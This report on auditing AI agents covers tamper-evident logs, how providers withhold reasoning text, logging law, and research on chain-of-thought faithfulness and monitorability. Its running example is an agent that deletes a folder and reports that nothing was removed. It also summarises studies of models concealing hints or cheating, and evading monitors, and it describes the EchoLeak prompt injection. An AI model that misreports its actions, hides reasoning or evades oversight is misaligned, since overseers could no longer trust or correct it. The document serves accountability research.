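*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) starts from the harsher assumption that the party keeping the log was never trustworthy. Clients send events to a logger, and auditors repeatedly require the logger to prove that it still has every event and hasn't rewritten any. With a hash chain, such a proof has to include every entry between the two points being compared. Crosby and Wallach instead use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until a single hash, the root, covers the whole log.

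For a log of three entries, let a, b and c be the hashes of the entries. The root is

R₃ = H( H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ □) )

where □ marks an empty place. To prove that the second entry is in the log, the logger hands over that entry, the hash a and the right-hand value H(c ‖ □). The auditor hashes the entry to get b, combines b with a, combines the result with the right-hand value and compares the outcome with the root. The auditor never needs to read the first or third entry.

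The saving is trivial with three entries but grows quickly, because doubling the length of the log adds only one more level to the tree. Crosby and Wallach could prove that a randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million events using about 3 kilobytes of data. A hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

The tree also provides an efficient way to show that a log has only grown. When a fourth entry arrives, with hash d, the root becomes R₄ = H( H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d) ). The logger supplies H(a ‖ b), c and d. The auditor can recompute both R₃ and R₄ from these values, which establishes that the first three entries are the same in both versions.

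A dishonest logger could keep two logs and show a different one to each auditor, and each log would pass these checks on its own. The auditors therefore have to compare the roots they receive, or the logger has to publish them where everyone sees the same ones. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log nobody examines isn't tamper-evident, whatever its structure. If the logger knows that no one will check a certain root, it can alter the events under it without being detected.

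Their guarantee starts once a client has correctly inserted an event, and they note that a malicious client could insert garbage. For an AI agent, the client is usually the harness, so a Merkle tree, like a hash chain, doesn't guarantee that the harness logged every event or logged it truthfully.

### Signatures, attestation and who writes the log

A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved an exact text. Anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the company that runs an agent signs each log entry, outsiders can't forge entries in its name, and the company can't easily disown them. But the company can still sign false entries. It can also rewrite the log and sign it again, although anyone who kept the earlier signed version could expose the change.

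Nian and colleagues rank protection on a four-level scale: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The scale measures only integrity, so a log at the top level may still be missing most of its events.

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft proposal for internet standards, describes attestation as a verifiable claim about what software was running, and in what configuration, at the time of the recorded action. In the seven-step run, an attestation could establish that the harness was an unmodified version with logging switched on. This would be evidence against false or missing entries caused by an operator tampering with the harness beforehand. The network request would still go unrecorded if the unmodified version doesn't log network traffic.

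Kuehlewind and Birkholz pair attestation with a transparency log, an append-only public register that issues a receipt for each record. The receipt makes it impossible to deny later that the record existed at that time with that content.

They also argue that who writes a log matters as much as its format, because an agent's record of its own actions isn't proof that a third party has to accept. Their design therefore calls for separate records from the user's side, the agent's side and each outside service, linked by shared identifiers. Each service records the request it received, not the agent's description of it. Schneier and Kelsey had suggested a related way to protect integrity, in which machines regularly enter each other's latest hashes in their own logs, so that a forger would have to alter several logs at once.

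Of the measures here, only separate authorship could uncover the network request, because the organisation's firewall, the operating system or the receiving server might have its own record of it. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't deal with a service that refuses to record, or with collusion among all the parties. If the script had contacted an attacker's server, the attacker would be unlikely to hand over its log, so the firewall would be a better source.

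### Audit trails for language models and agents

Recent proposals apply these methods to AI systems. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes an audit trail for organisations that adapt and deploy models. In a hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, reviewers need to know which version of the model was live, which prompt templates and settings were active, and who approved them. In many organisations these facts are scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and emails. The trail combines technical events, such as a deployment or a changed setting, with human decisions, such as an approval or a waiver and the reasons for it.

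Ojewale and colleagues' demonstration software writes each event as a line in a file, links the lines with a SHA-256 hash chain, and can replay the chain to find the first mismatch. Because the replay checks the file only against itself, someone who controls the file could cut off its end or rebuild the whole chain without causing a mismatch. They describe a verified timeline as complete only "relative to the stored log". Their broader design allows for the usual remedies, signatures and outside timestamps.

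Nian and colleagues object that this trail records the lifecycle of a model rather than the run of an agent. It has event types for fine-tuning and deployment but none for tool calls, retries or handing work to another agent. Their own tool, Aegis, intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against a set of rules and writes a signed, hash-chained record of the call, its arguments, its output and the decision. Strong integrity protection adds little delay, since the median over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds and a model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond.

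There is less evidence for the rest of their programme. They tested tools they had built themselves, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system with known violations. Aegis would have given an auditor of the seven-step run a well-protected record of the script's command and output. But it works at the level of tool calls, so it would probably have missed a request that the script made while running.

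Few existing systems go even this far. Wang and colleagues found no reports of tamper-evidence, signing or attestation in the agent tracing systems they compared, and they point out that whoever operates such an agent could edit, shorten or reorder its trace. This is acceptable for debugging, where the people who read the trace also produced it, but auditors often read traces that someone else produced. Nian and colleagues found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches they surveyed. Both findings come from published descriptions, so some systems may have protections that nobody has written up.

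### Estimating completeness by sampling

An auditor cannot measure a log's completeness from the log alone, because the missing events are not in it. The auditor can estimate it, however, by taking effects that an independent source recorded and looking for them in the log.

Suppose that a firewall and a set of file backups together show several thousand connections and file changes that a company's agents made in a month. An auditor draws 100 of them at random and finds matching log entries for 92. The estimated completeness is 92%. To allow for the luck of the draw, the auditor can use the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions:

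( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

With p = 0.92, n = 100 and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 96%. A sample of 1,000 with 920 matches would narrow it to between 90% and 94%. If all 100 entries in the smaller sample matched, the lower limit would still be only about 96%, so a small sample with no mismatches doesn't establish that the whole log is free of them.

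The formula assumes that the 100 effects are independent. If they came from only five runs, and one of those runs had a broken logger, the true uncertainty would be much larger. The eight misses are also worth examining more closely than the percentage. If all eight were connections that scripts opened while running, the auditor has found a class of events that the harness doesn't record, and the log may be complete for everything else.

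A larger problem is that the estimate covers only effects that left a trace outside the log. Suppose 1,000 effects left such a trace and 300 did not. If the log has 92% of the first group and half of the second, its overall completeness is 82%. If it has none of the second, its completeness is 71%. The sample of 100 would look the same in both cases. The auditor also can't assume that the two groups are alike, because if the firewall and the backups missed an effect, the harness may well have missed it for the same reason.

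The outside source also has to be independent of the agent's log. If the same monitoring software produced both the firewall's list and the agent's log, they would agree almost perfectly and share the same gaps.

To test whether log entries are true, the auditor samples in the opposite direction, drawing entries from the log and looking for the matching effects outside it. If the log records a file that no backup contains, the entry may be false, or the agent may have deleted the file before the next backup.

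### How much to log

One reason to keep everything the model read and wrote is that auditors may need to reconstruct its context. If the harness discards the changelog page, nobody can later establish that the agent saw the false statement, or rerun the model with that statement removed. Nian and colleagues' result about missing fields also supports keeping everything. People who design a log can't foresee every question auditors will ask, and auditors can't answer a question that depends on a discarded field.

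This argument also applies to reasoning text, because what the model wrote at step 4 was part of its input at step 6. It holds even if the text isn't an accurate account of why the agent ran the script.

Objections to keeping complete traces concern privacy, security, cost and the status of the reasoning text. Wang and colleagues note that traces may contain personal data, confidential documents, passwords and other credentials, and items from an agent's long-term memory. A store of such material is an attractive target for attackers. Records without content can also be revealing. Kuehlewind and Birkholz explain that the identifiers that link records across services also let someone follow a user's activity from one service to the next. Ojewale and colleagues prefer keeping details about an exchange to keeping its raw text, and they warn that audit logs shouldn't become an excuse for surveillance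 of workers or users.

The volume of data is the weakest of these objections, at least for a single run. In a run of 200 steps that each add 1,000 tokens, saving the full context at every step would mean storing about 20 million tokens, nearly all of them repeated. A harness can instead store each item once, 200,000 tokens in total, and keep a short list of which items the context contained at each step. It would also need to save any notice from the provider that the server had cleared or replaced something. Volume is still a real burden across a large organisation, and Ojewale and colleagues expect trails of millions of records that people can use only with software to search and summarise them.

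Privacy is harder to reconcile with full logging. Nian and colleagues blame the difficulty on poor design and suggest selective recording, redaction, encryption and hashed summaries. They concede that they haven't shown which of these would preserve enough detail for an audit. Wang and colleagues see a direct conflict, because selective disclosure can remove the material that a verifier needs to check.

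One compromise is to put only a hash of each text in the tamper-evident log and store the text itself elsewhere, under tighter control. An authorised auditor can confirm that the stored text is unchanged, while other readers of the log see only the hash. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose this for prompts and tool outputs, and note that the entry still reveals when an exchange took place. Hashing offers little secrecy for short, predictable texts. For example, anyone can recover a phone number by hashing every possible number until one matches. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this. The hash can't restore deleted text, so the compromise protects integrity but doesn't settle how long to keep the text.

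Crosby and Wallach's tree offers some help with that decision. Clients can flag important events when they insert them, and the logger can later delete the rest under an agreed rule and prove that it removed no flagged events. Choosing which events to flag is difficult. At step 3, the changelog looked like any other web page, and nothing marked it as important until the folder was gone.

Signing and hash-chaining an agent's reasoning text may make the agent's own account look like established fact. This is a reason to label the text as written by the model rather than discard it.

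## What providers, standards and laws make available to auditors

The transcript of the seven-step run contained the model's full reasoning text. For an agent built on a current model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, an outside auditor would get at most a summary of that text, because the provider withholds the full version. The operator, the company that builds and runs the agent, decides how much of everything else to save. Technical standards and laws could require providers and operators to keep and disclose more, but so far they require little.

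### How three providers handle reasoning text

None of the three providers dates its developer documentation, but the models covered indicate how recent it is. Anthropic's guide includes Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's includes GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. Google's *Gemini thinking* goes up to Gemini 3.8 Flash and omits Gemini 4, so it may lag behind Google's current practice.

All three withhold the raw text. They differ in what they send instead:

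| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | On request | On request for newer models | On request |
| Encrypted copy | By default, if OpenAI doesn't store the conversation | In every reasoning block | In every reasoning step |
| Between tool calls | Operator sends the reasoning items back, or OpenAI's server supplies them | Operator must send the blocks back unchanged | Operator sends the steps back, or Google's server supplies them |
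| Between turns | Kept by default from GPT-5.6 on | Kept by default on newer models | Kept from Gemini 3.5 Flash on, if the encrypted copies are in the request |

Anthropic used to disclose more of its models' reasoning. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return summaries. Through Claude Opus 4.6, operators received these summaries by default. Starting with Opus 4.7, the reasoning field is empty unless the operator requests a summary, so an operator that never changed the setting has no readable reasoning in its logs.

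A different model writes Anthropic's summaries, and the model doing the work never sees them. Some recent Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls for the person watching the agent. These updates come back in the same format as reasoning, and when an operator asks for all summaries, nothing distinguishes the two. An auditor could mistake an update for the agent's private reasoning. Asking the model to write out its reasoning in its answer may not help, because several Claude models can refuse.

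Models that operators run on their own machines are an exception. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* noted that gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable model, gives full access to its reasoning.

### What a summary or an encrypted block still shows

An auditor can use a summary to find conflicts with the rest of the record. For example, if the summary for step 6 includes the model's conclusion that the tests passed, but the tool calls include no test run, that conclusion had no basis in the run. An omission from a summary is weaker evidence. If the summary for step 4 doesn't mention the folder, the full text may still have mentioned it. Anthropic describes its summaries as preserving the key ideas, which may not include the detail an auditor needs.

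An encrypted block shows that the model reasoned at that point in the run, and usage data show roughly how much. OpenAI and Google report the number of reasoning tokens in each response. In one of Google's examples, the model used 297 tokens for reasoning and 171 for its answer. Anthropic's server can verify that a block came from a Claude model, which makes it harder for an operator to fake one.

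Anthropic's server decrypts the block to rebuild the original reasoning for the model's next step, so Anthropic could in principle recover the text for an investigation if the operator had kept the block. An August 2026 update to *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a post on a cryptography blog, reports that researchers had developed a working attack on this protection.

Because the server restores the full text, the model's input differs from what the auditor reads. In the seven-step run, the operator's log might contain a one-sentence summary of step 4, while the model at step 6 worked from the whole passage. If the operator had left summaries off and later put its own text in the empty field, Anthropic's server would have ignored it. An operator can therefore save everything it sends and receives and still be unable to reconstruct the model's context.

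Compaction can also make a trace harder to audit. In one OpenAI example of compacted output, only the user's request remains readable next to the encrypted item. According to OpenAI's compaction guide, that item can include the descriptions of tools the operator added partway through the run. If the operator kept no other copy of those descriptions, an auditor couldn't tell from later requests which tools the model had available.

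### Limits on replay

Encrypted reasoning also restricts replay, the practice of rerunning the model from a saved point to test what its actions depended on. OpenAI's newest models lose any reasoning that follows an edit. On Anthropic's newest models, changing an earlier message invalidates every reasoning block after it, and the server may reject the request.

An auditor of the seven-step run could still delete the false statement from the changelog page and let the model continue from step 3, because the model had not yet reasoned about the page. But the auditor could not change the page and keep the reasoning from step 4. That combination would help show whether the final report depended on the page or on what the agent had written about it.

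Outside auditors generally can't replay encrypted reasoning from their own accounts. OpenAI removes reasoning items that another organisation tries to reuse. For four of its recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic accepts reasoning blocks only from the account that produced them or a linked one. The auditor therefore needs the operator to run the replay or provide access to its account.

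Even an unchanged replay may produce a different result, because a model's output is partly random. Anthropic's newest models reject any change to temperature, the setting developers traditionally lowered to reduce this randomness. An auditor would have to repeat each version of the run many times and compare how often the agent took the action.

### Why providers withhold the text

Providers withhold raw reasoning partly to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reasoning text is especially useful for this because it contains the intermediate steps. OpenAI removes reasoning items when a user switches models or organisations, and calls this one of its "safeguards against distillation". Anthropic says more vaguely that summaries prevent misuse.

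The other reason is safety. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it argued that hidden reasoning could help it monitor the model, but only if that reasoning was left unaltered. If customers could read all of this reasoning, the company would have an incentive to train the model to keep it polite and inoffensive. OpenAI also cited competitive advantage.

Experiments support the worry about training. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites work by Baker and colleagues, who found that strong training pressure on reasoning text can teach a model to hide bad behaviour. For example, a model penalised for writing about cheating on a task may stop writing about it but continue to cheat, which would leave an auditor with less evidence in the transcript.

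Both reasons justify keeping reasoning text from the public, but neither is a good reason to withhold it from an auditor bound by confidentiality. A few transcripts in a secure room would be of little use to a competitor, and reading them puts no pressure on the model unless the developer trains on the auditor's reaction. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post from the Social Science Research Council, similarly objects that showing only a sanitised summary affects outside auditors as well as users.

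### How long the data last

Providers also delete data on a schedule. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of August 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it. In July 2026, Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026), an independent tracker, reported that Google lets paying customers choose whether it stores their interactions for 7, 14, 28 or 55 days.

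A developer tried to download the encrypted reasoning from a stored conversation, but OpenAI's server rejected the request. The developer's July 2025 forum post about this, *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, implies a limit of about 30 days.

These periods matter most for operators that leave storage to the provider. OpenAI and Google both let an operator send only the newest message with an identifier, and the server supplies the rest of the conversation. If such an operator kept few records of its own and a user noticed the missing folder three months later, the history of the run could be gone. An operator that manages the conversation itself has to hold the full history during the run and can archive it for as long as it likes.

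### Standards for recording runs

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project whose formats many companies use to collect performance data from software. Its conventions for generative AI represent each model call and tool execution as a span, a timed record linked to the operation that started it. In the late 2025 versions, which the project still classed as under development, a model call's span had to include the operation type and the provider. It would normally also include the model's name, token counts and the reason the model stopped writing.

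Unless the operator opted in, the spans left out the instructions, the messages, and the arguments and results of tool calls. With the default settings, the record of the seven-step run would show three model calls and two tool executions, with their names and durations, but not the changelog page or the command that ran the script. Even if the operator opted in to recording all content, the software couldn't record reasoning that the provider had not returned.

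Two proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, deal directly with auditing. Both are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after six months unless someone updates or replaces them. The IETF says they should be cited only as work in progress.

The draft by Kuehlewind and Birkholz dates from May 2026, and that version expired on 19 November. It sorts the separate records that each participant keeps into four types:

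- Interaction records contain what passed between the user and the agent, including prompts, approvals and refusals.
- Action records contain what happened at the point where an action took effect.
- Delegation records show who passed authority to whom, and with what limits.
- Authorization transition records show how permissions changed during the run.

The last type would let an auditor work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. In the seven-step run, the auditor could check whether the user's request to upgrade a library came with permission to delete folders. But the agent's permissions don't explain its choice. The draft's examples of what an agent should make observable include prompts and tool calls but not reasoning text.

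*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a file format. This version of the draft dates from March 2026 and expired on 29 September. Each record has 11 mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's identity and version, the type of action, its outcome and a hash of the previous record. The seven types of action include tool calls, tool responses, decisions and errors.

To protect privacy, Sharif's format stores hashes in place of most content. The record of a tool call has the tool's name and a hash of the parameters, and the record of the response has a hash of what the tool returned. The record of a decision can optionally include a hash of the reasoning text, a confidence score and the number of alternatives the agent considered. A language model would usually self-report the score and the number of alternatives.

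For the seven-step run, such a log would show that the agent called a fetch tool and a command tool, and it would probably record both outcomes as "success". It would contain the false statement and the line about the deletion only as hashes. Nobody could use the log to find out what the agent had read unless someone had kept the page and the output elsewhere.

### Logging duties in law

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, which include AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 12 requires that these systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system after its release and overseeing its operation. Article 19 requires the system's provider, the company that puts it on the market, to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at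 least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date Sharif's draft still gives. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

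The Act doesn't define "events", so it's debatable whether the word covers reasoning text. A tool call that deletes a customer's files would almost certainly count. Reasoning text arguably counts too, because a model may write down a plan before carrying it out, which would help to identify risks. But the Act's most specific list, for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, suggests otherwise. It includes the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result, but none of the system's intermediate steps. Sharif's format, which he designed to satisfy Article 12, makes even a hash of the reasoning optional.

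The phrase "under the company's control" creates a second difficulty, because an operator that builds a recruitment agent on a Claude model controls the encrypted blocks it receives but not the text inside them. The operator could probably meet a duty to keep logs for six months by storing blocks it can't read. Many agents, including most coding assistants, fall outside the high-risk category.

The US states of California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents to state authorities, and Illinois also requires an annual independent audit. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that these laws don't specify what investigation should follow an incident or what evidence the developer must keep. A developer could therefore report an incident on time even though its routine deletions had already removed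 the records needed to explain it.

Courts have little experience with agent records. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, an article for legal professionals, notes that no court order has yet directly tested how to authenticate an agent's log. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems that would help, was still awaiting publication.

### What investigators would need

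Ezell and colleagues first identify the causes an investigator may need to distinguish, then work out which records that requires. They borrow this approach from aviation and other fields that routinely investigate accidents. A cause may lie in how developers built the system, in the circumstances of the run, or in the agent's failure to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. They stress that this last category describes visible behaviour and doesn't assume that an agent has a human-like mind.

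Their proposal separates what belongs in an incident report from the more sensitive material that developers and operators should retain and show to investigators on request. Much of the second list is out of an outside auditor's reach today:

| What to retain | What an outside auditor can get |
|---|---|
| System and user prompts, web pages and other outside information | The operator's copies, if it saved them |
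| Inputs and outputs of each part of the harness, with times and identifiers | The operator's copies, if it saved them |
| Reasoning text | Usually a summary at most |
| Model responses and actions | The operator's copies, but not side effects that no tool result mentions |
| Model version, settings and random seeds | The version and some settings |
| Change logs for the model, its training and the harness | Whatever the developer and operator agree to show |
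| Each tool's version, permissions, errors, and state before, during and after use | Partial records, since transcripts rarely include a tool's full state |

The state of each tool is an unusual item on the list. A transcript of the seven-step run gives the script's output, but copies of the project folder from before and after step 5 would show which files disappeared. Ezell and colleagues also want investigators of serious incidents to have secure access to the same version of the model in the same environment, so they can re-create what happened.

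Ezell and colleagues' main example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that caused Copilot to reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a genuine request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The remedy might differ, since the first would be a failure to identify who gave the instructions and the second a failure to refuse them. They ask for the model's reasoning text to help settle this, but acknowledge that this text doesn't always reflect how the model reached its output.

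They suggest keeping complete logs for a default initial period and extending it if an investigation begins. They would keep logs longer from the start for agents that handle money or can access users' accounts. This compromise with privacy and cost works only if someone notices the incident before the initial period ends. For customers with zero-retention agreements, they accept that a full investigation may be impossible and suggest strict criteria for who can have such an agreement.

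### Does accountability depend on readable reasoning?

In *Suspicious Minds*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (November 2026) argued that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability. In their view, developers must not make these systems more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise them. They wrote after a summer in which several companies' agents had broken into outside computer systems.

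The law often treats the same act differently depending on what the person knew or intended. Deleting a client's files, for example, may be an accident, negligence or a crime. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues warned in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that agents would increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. If a court compared the agent in the seven-step run to a person, it would want to know whether the agent had noticed the deletion before it reported that nothing was removed. If the provider withholds the reasoning text, or the model reasons without writing anything down, the court loses one of its few sources of evidence of this.

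The strongest objection is that the law can hold companies responsible without settling what an agent knew. Courts already make manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without asking about anyone's state of mind, and they could treat agents the same way. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, favours using liability to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct, but thinks this would require three changes to current law. Under such a rule, the user in the seven-step run would need to prove only that the operator's agent ran the script and that the script deleted the folder, and the tool call and its output would be enough to prove both.

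The objection holds for compensating the user, but it is weaker for dividing the cost among the operator, the model's developer and whoever wrote the false changelog. That division depends on whether the false statement caused the agent to run the script, and a replay without the statement would be better evidence of this than the agent's own account. For that purpose, a legal right to have the operator and provider rerun the model may be more useful to an auditor than a right to read its reasoning. The reasoning is harder to replace as evidence of intent, because a replay can show that an agent would have behaved differently with other information, but not whether it meant to deceive the user at step 7.

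## Experiments on whether written reasoning shows what an agent knew

Suppose an auditor of the seven-step run gets past the provider's restrictions and reads the model's full reasoning text. At step 4 the text includes a reason for running the script, but at step 6 it omits the deleted folder, although the line about the deletion was already in the context. The auditor has to decide how far to believe the stated reason and whether the omission means the agent overlooked the deletion. Researchers have studied both problems by giving models information whose effect they can measure and then reading what the models wrote.

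### Planting a hint

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again, with a hint in the prompt that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the model's reasoning text mentions the hint in those cases.

This separates the three senses of "knew". The researchers put the hint in the context, so the model has seen it. The switch is evidence that the model used it, and the reasoning text shows whether the model stated it.

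Some switches to the hinted answer happen by chance, because a model's output is partly random. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions. After the hint, it switches to the hinted answer 200 times and to one of the two remaining options 60 times. The hint doesn't explain those 60 switches, which average 30 per option, so chance probably accounts for about 30 of the 200. If the model mentions the hint in 50 of the 200 cases, the estimated rate at which it acknowledges the hint's influence is 50 out of 170, or 29%, instead of 50 out of 200, or 25%.

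Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six types of hint. Four were innocuous: a professor's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model itself, a symbol marking the right option in worked examples, and an answer in the question's metadata. The other two were grading code that contained the answer and a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Averaged over the six types, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and R1 in 39%. Both models mentioned hints less often on graduate-level science questions than on an easier set.

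The same team also trained a model in six environments where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six environments, it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

These results show that a model can read something, act on it and write a page of reasoning without mentioning it. The percentages don't transfer to today's agents, because both models are nearly two years old and answering a multiple-choice question is very different from working on a software project. A hint is also unusually easy to follow without writing about it, because the model only has to copy a letter. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) criticises faithfulness tests for mostly using simple questions and for not separating what a model needs to write down from what it only tends to write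 down.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is the degree to which reasoning text reflects what determined the model's output. Much of the work since Chen and colleagues' experiment has instead measured monitorability, the degree to which an observer can tell from the available records what an AI system is doing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts reasoning text, actions, outputs and any other available evidence among those records in its *Technical primer* (2026).

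Written reasoning can be useful to a monitor even if it is unfaithful. At step 4, the agent wrote that the folder was safe to delete and that it would run the script next. A monitor could have stopped the run then, whether or not the agent's false statement about the folder was its real reason. Conversely, a model might record its reasons accurately in a shorthand that nobody else can follow.

A monitor mainly has to recognise that something harmful is about to happen, while an auditor usually knows what happened and wants to know why. Faithfulness therefore matters more to the auditor, and a high monitorability score is only indirect evidence that an auditor can trust the reasons in a transcript.

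*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores reasoning text on legibility, which is whether a person can read and follow it, and coverage, which is whether it contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the final output. The method explicitly excludes faithfulness, so a derivation could score well on both even if the model had reached its answer in some other way and written the derivation afterwards.

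*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, uses three kinds of test. An intervention test, such as the planted hint, changes the input and checks whether a monitor can detect the effect of the change from the reasoning. A process test examines how the model reached its answer. An outcome-property test checks whether the reasoning reveals something observable in the result, such as a secret side task that the agent completed. Monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors given only the actions. Leading models were generally monitorable, though not perfectly, and longer reasoning usually revealed more.

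The researchers also found that developers can make monitoring easier by running a smaller model that reasons at greater length instead of a large model that reasons little. The smaller model can match the larger one's ability, but it takes more computing power to run.

Asking the model follow-up questions and passing the new reasoning to the monitor also helped. An auditor could do the same after an incident, but would need to treat the answers with care because they come from the surviving records and whatever the questions suggest. They may be plausible reconstructions of the decision, much like ones the auditor could have written.

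Reasoning text can be informative even when monitoring fails to catch an incident. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions and looks for the earliest one that failed. The last condition, that the monitor catches the harm, can fail because the monitor is weak, even if the agent wrote down everything relevant. An auditor who rereads the transcript may then find what the monitor missed.

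### Tasks that are too hard to do silently

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why reasoning text may be revealing. A model may have a propensity to think out loud, so it usually does this even when it doesn't have to. On hard tasks, thinking out loud may also be a necessity, because the model can't complete the task otherwise. Evidence that rests on necessity is stronger, because a model can more easily stop thinking out loud when the task doesn't require it.

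The argument that models need written reasoning for long chains of steps comes from the structure of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A Transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and a result from a late layer can't return to an early one within the same pass. To use that result in an early layer, the model has to write it down, and the written tokens then enter the stack at the bottom. The text therefore acts as working memory.

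As a simplified example, suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer can carry out one step that depends on the step before. The model could do a task with 80 such steps in a single pass, without writing anything. A task with 1,000 steps needs at least ten passes, so the model has to write down intermediate results at least nine times.

Korbak and colleagues turn this into a claim they call the externalized reasoning property: on sufficiently difficult tasks, Transformers must use the text as working memory, and people can understand that text by default. The claim that people can understand it rests on how models behave after learning from human writing. The structure of the Transformer doesn't guarantee it, so a model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. Even where the property holds, it implies only that some of the reasoning is in the text. A model might write out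 the harmless part of a plan and work out the rest internally.

They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They expect many do, especially schemes that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. But as people entrust agents with more important tasks, a harmful act may take no more thought than a harmless one.

This limits how useful the argument is for auditing ordinary agent runs. Deciding to run a migration script or to leave a deletion out of a final report takes very little reasoning, so the agent in the seven-step run didn't need to write anything before doing either. Whatever it did write came from its propensity to write out its reasoning, as in the hint experiments. If the agent had spent 300 steps disguising the deletion across several files, it would have needed to keep track of its plan somewhere, and the auditor would have a much better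 chance of finding signs of it.

### Whether models still need to write things down

Two reports from AISI suggest that the necessity argument covers fewer tasks than it did in 2025. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities. It examines several sources of evidence about a model, including its behaviour, reasoning text and internal activity, and concludes that the foundations of current oversight will probably erode unless developers act to preserve them.

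The institute then measured some of these properties in models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

One test used mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing any working. The researchers estimated each problem's difficulty as the time a strong student in mathematics competitions would need, not the time the model took. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous models tested.

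The jump from six minutes to 40 matters most for tasks that take a person somewhere between those two times. A minute of a student's mathematics doesn't convert neatly into a minute of planning a software change, but the direction is clear enough. Auditors could once assume that a moderately complex plan would leave some working in the text, but that assumption is much less safe for a model like Astra. Little has changed for choices that take a person a few seconds, because earlier models could also make those without writing out their reasoning.

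In another test, the researchers asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning while they worked. 凤凰网 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones, but had trouble keeping it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. Because the models were told to omit the content, the test doesn't measure how often a model omits something on its own initiative. The effect of length is encouraging for auditors, because a model has many chances during a long run to reveal something it is trying to leave out. It has hardly any in a two-sentence note before a command.

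Models' ability to control their written reasoning seems to have grown within the year. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that the leading reasoning models had little such control and presented this as reassuring.

By November, OpenAI was less reassuring. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and others, examined how different stages of development affect how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. The first bears directly on whether written reasoning is necessary, and the second on whether an auditor can rely on the model's habits. Neither measures what models leave out in use, and the researchers call both imperfect proxies for monitorability.

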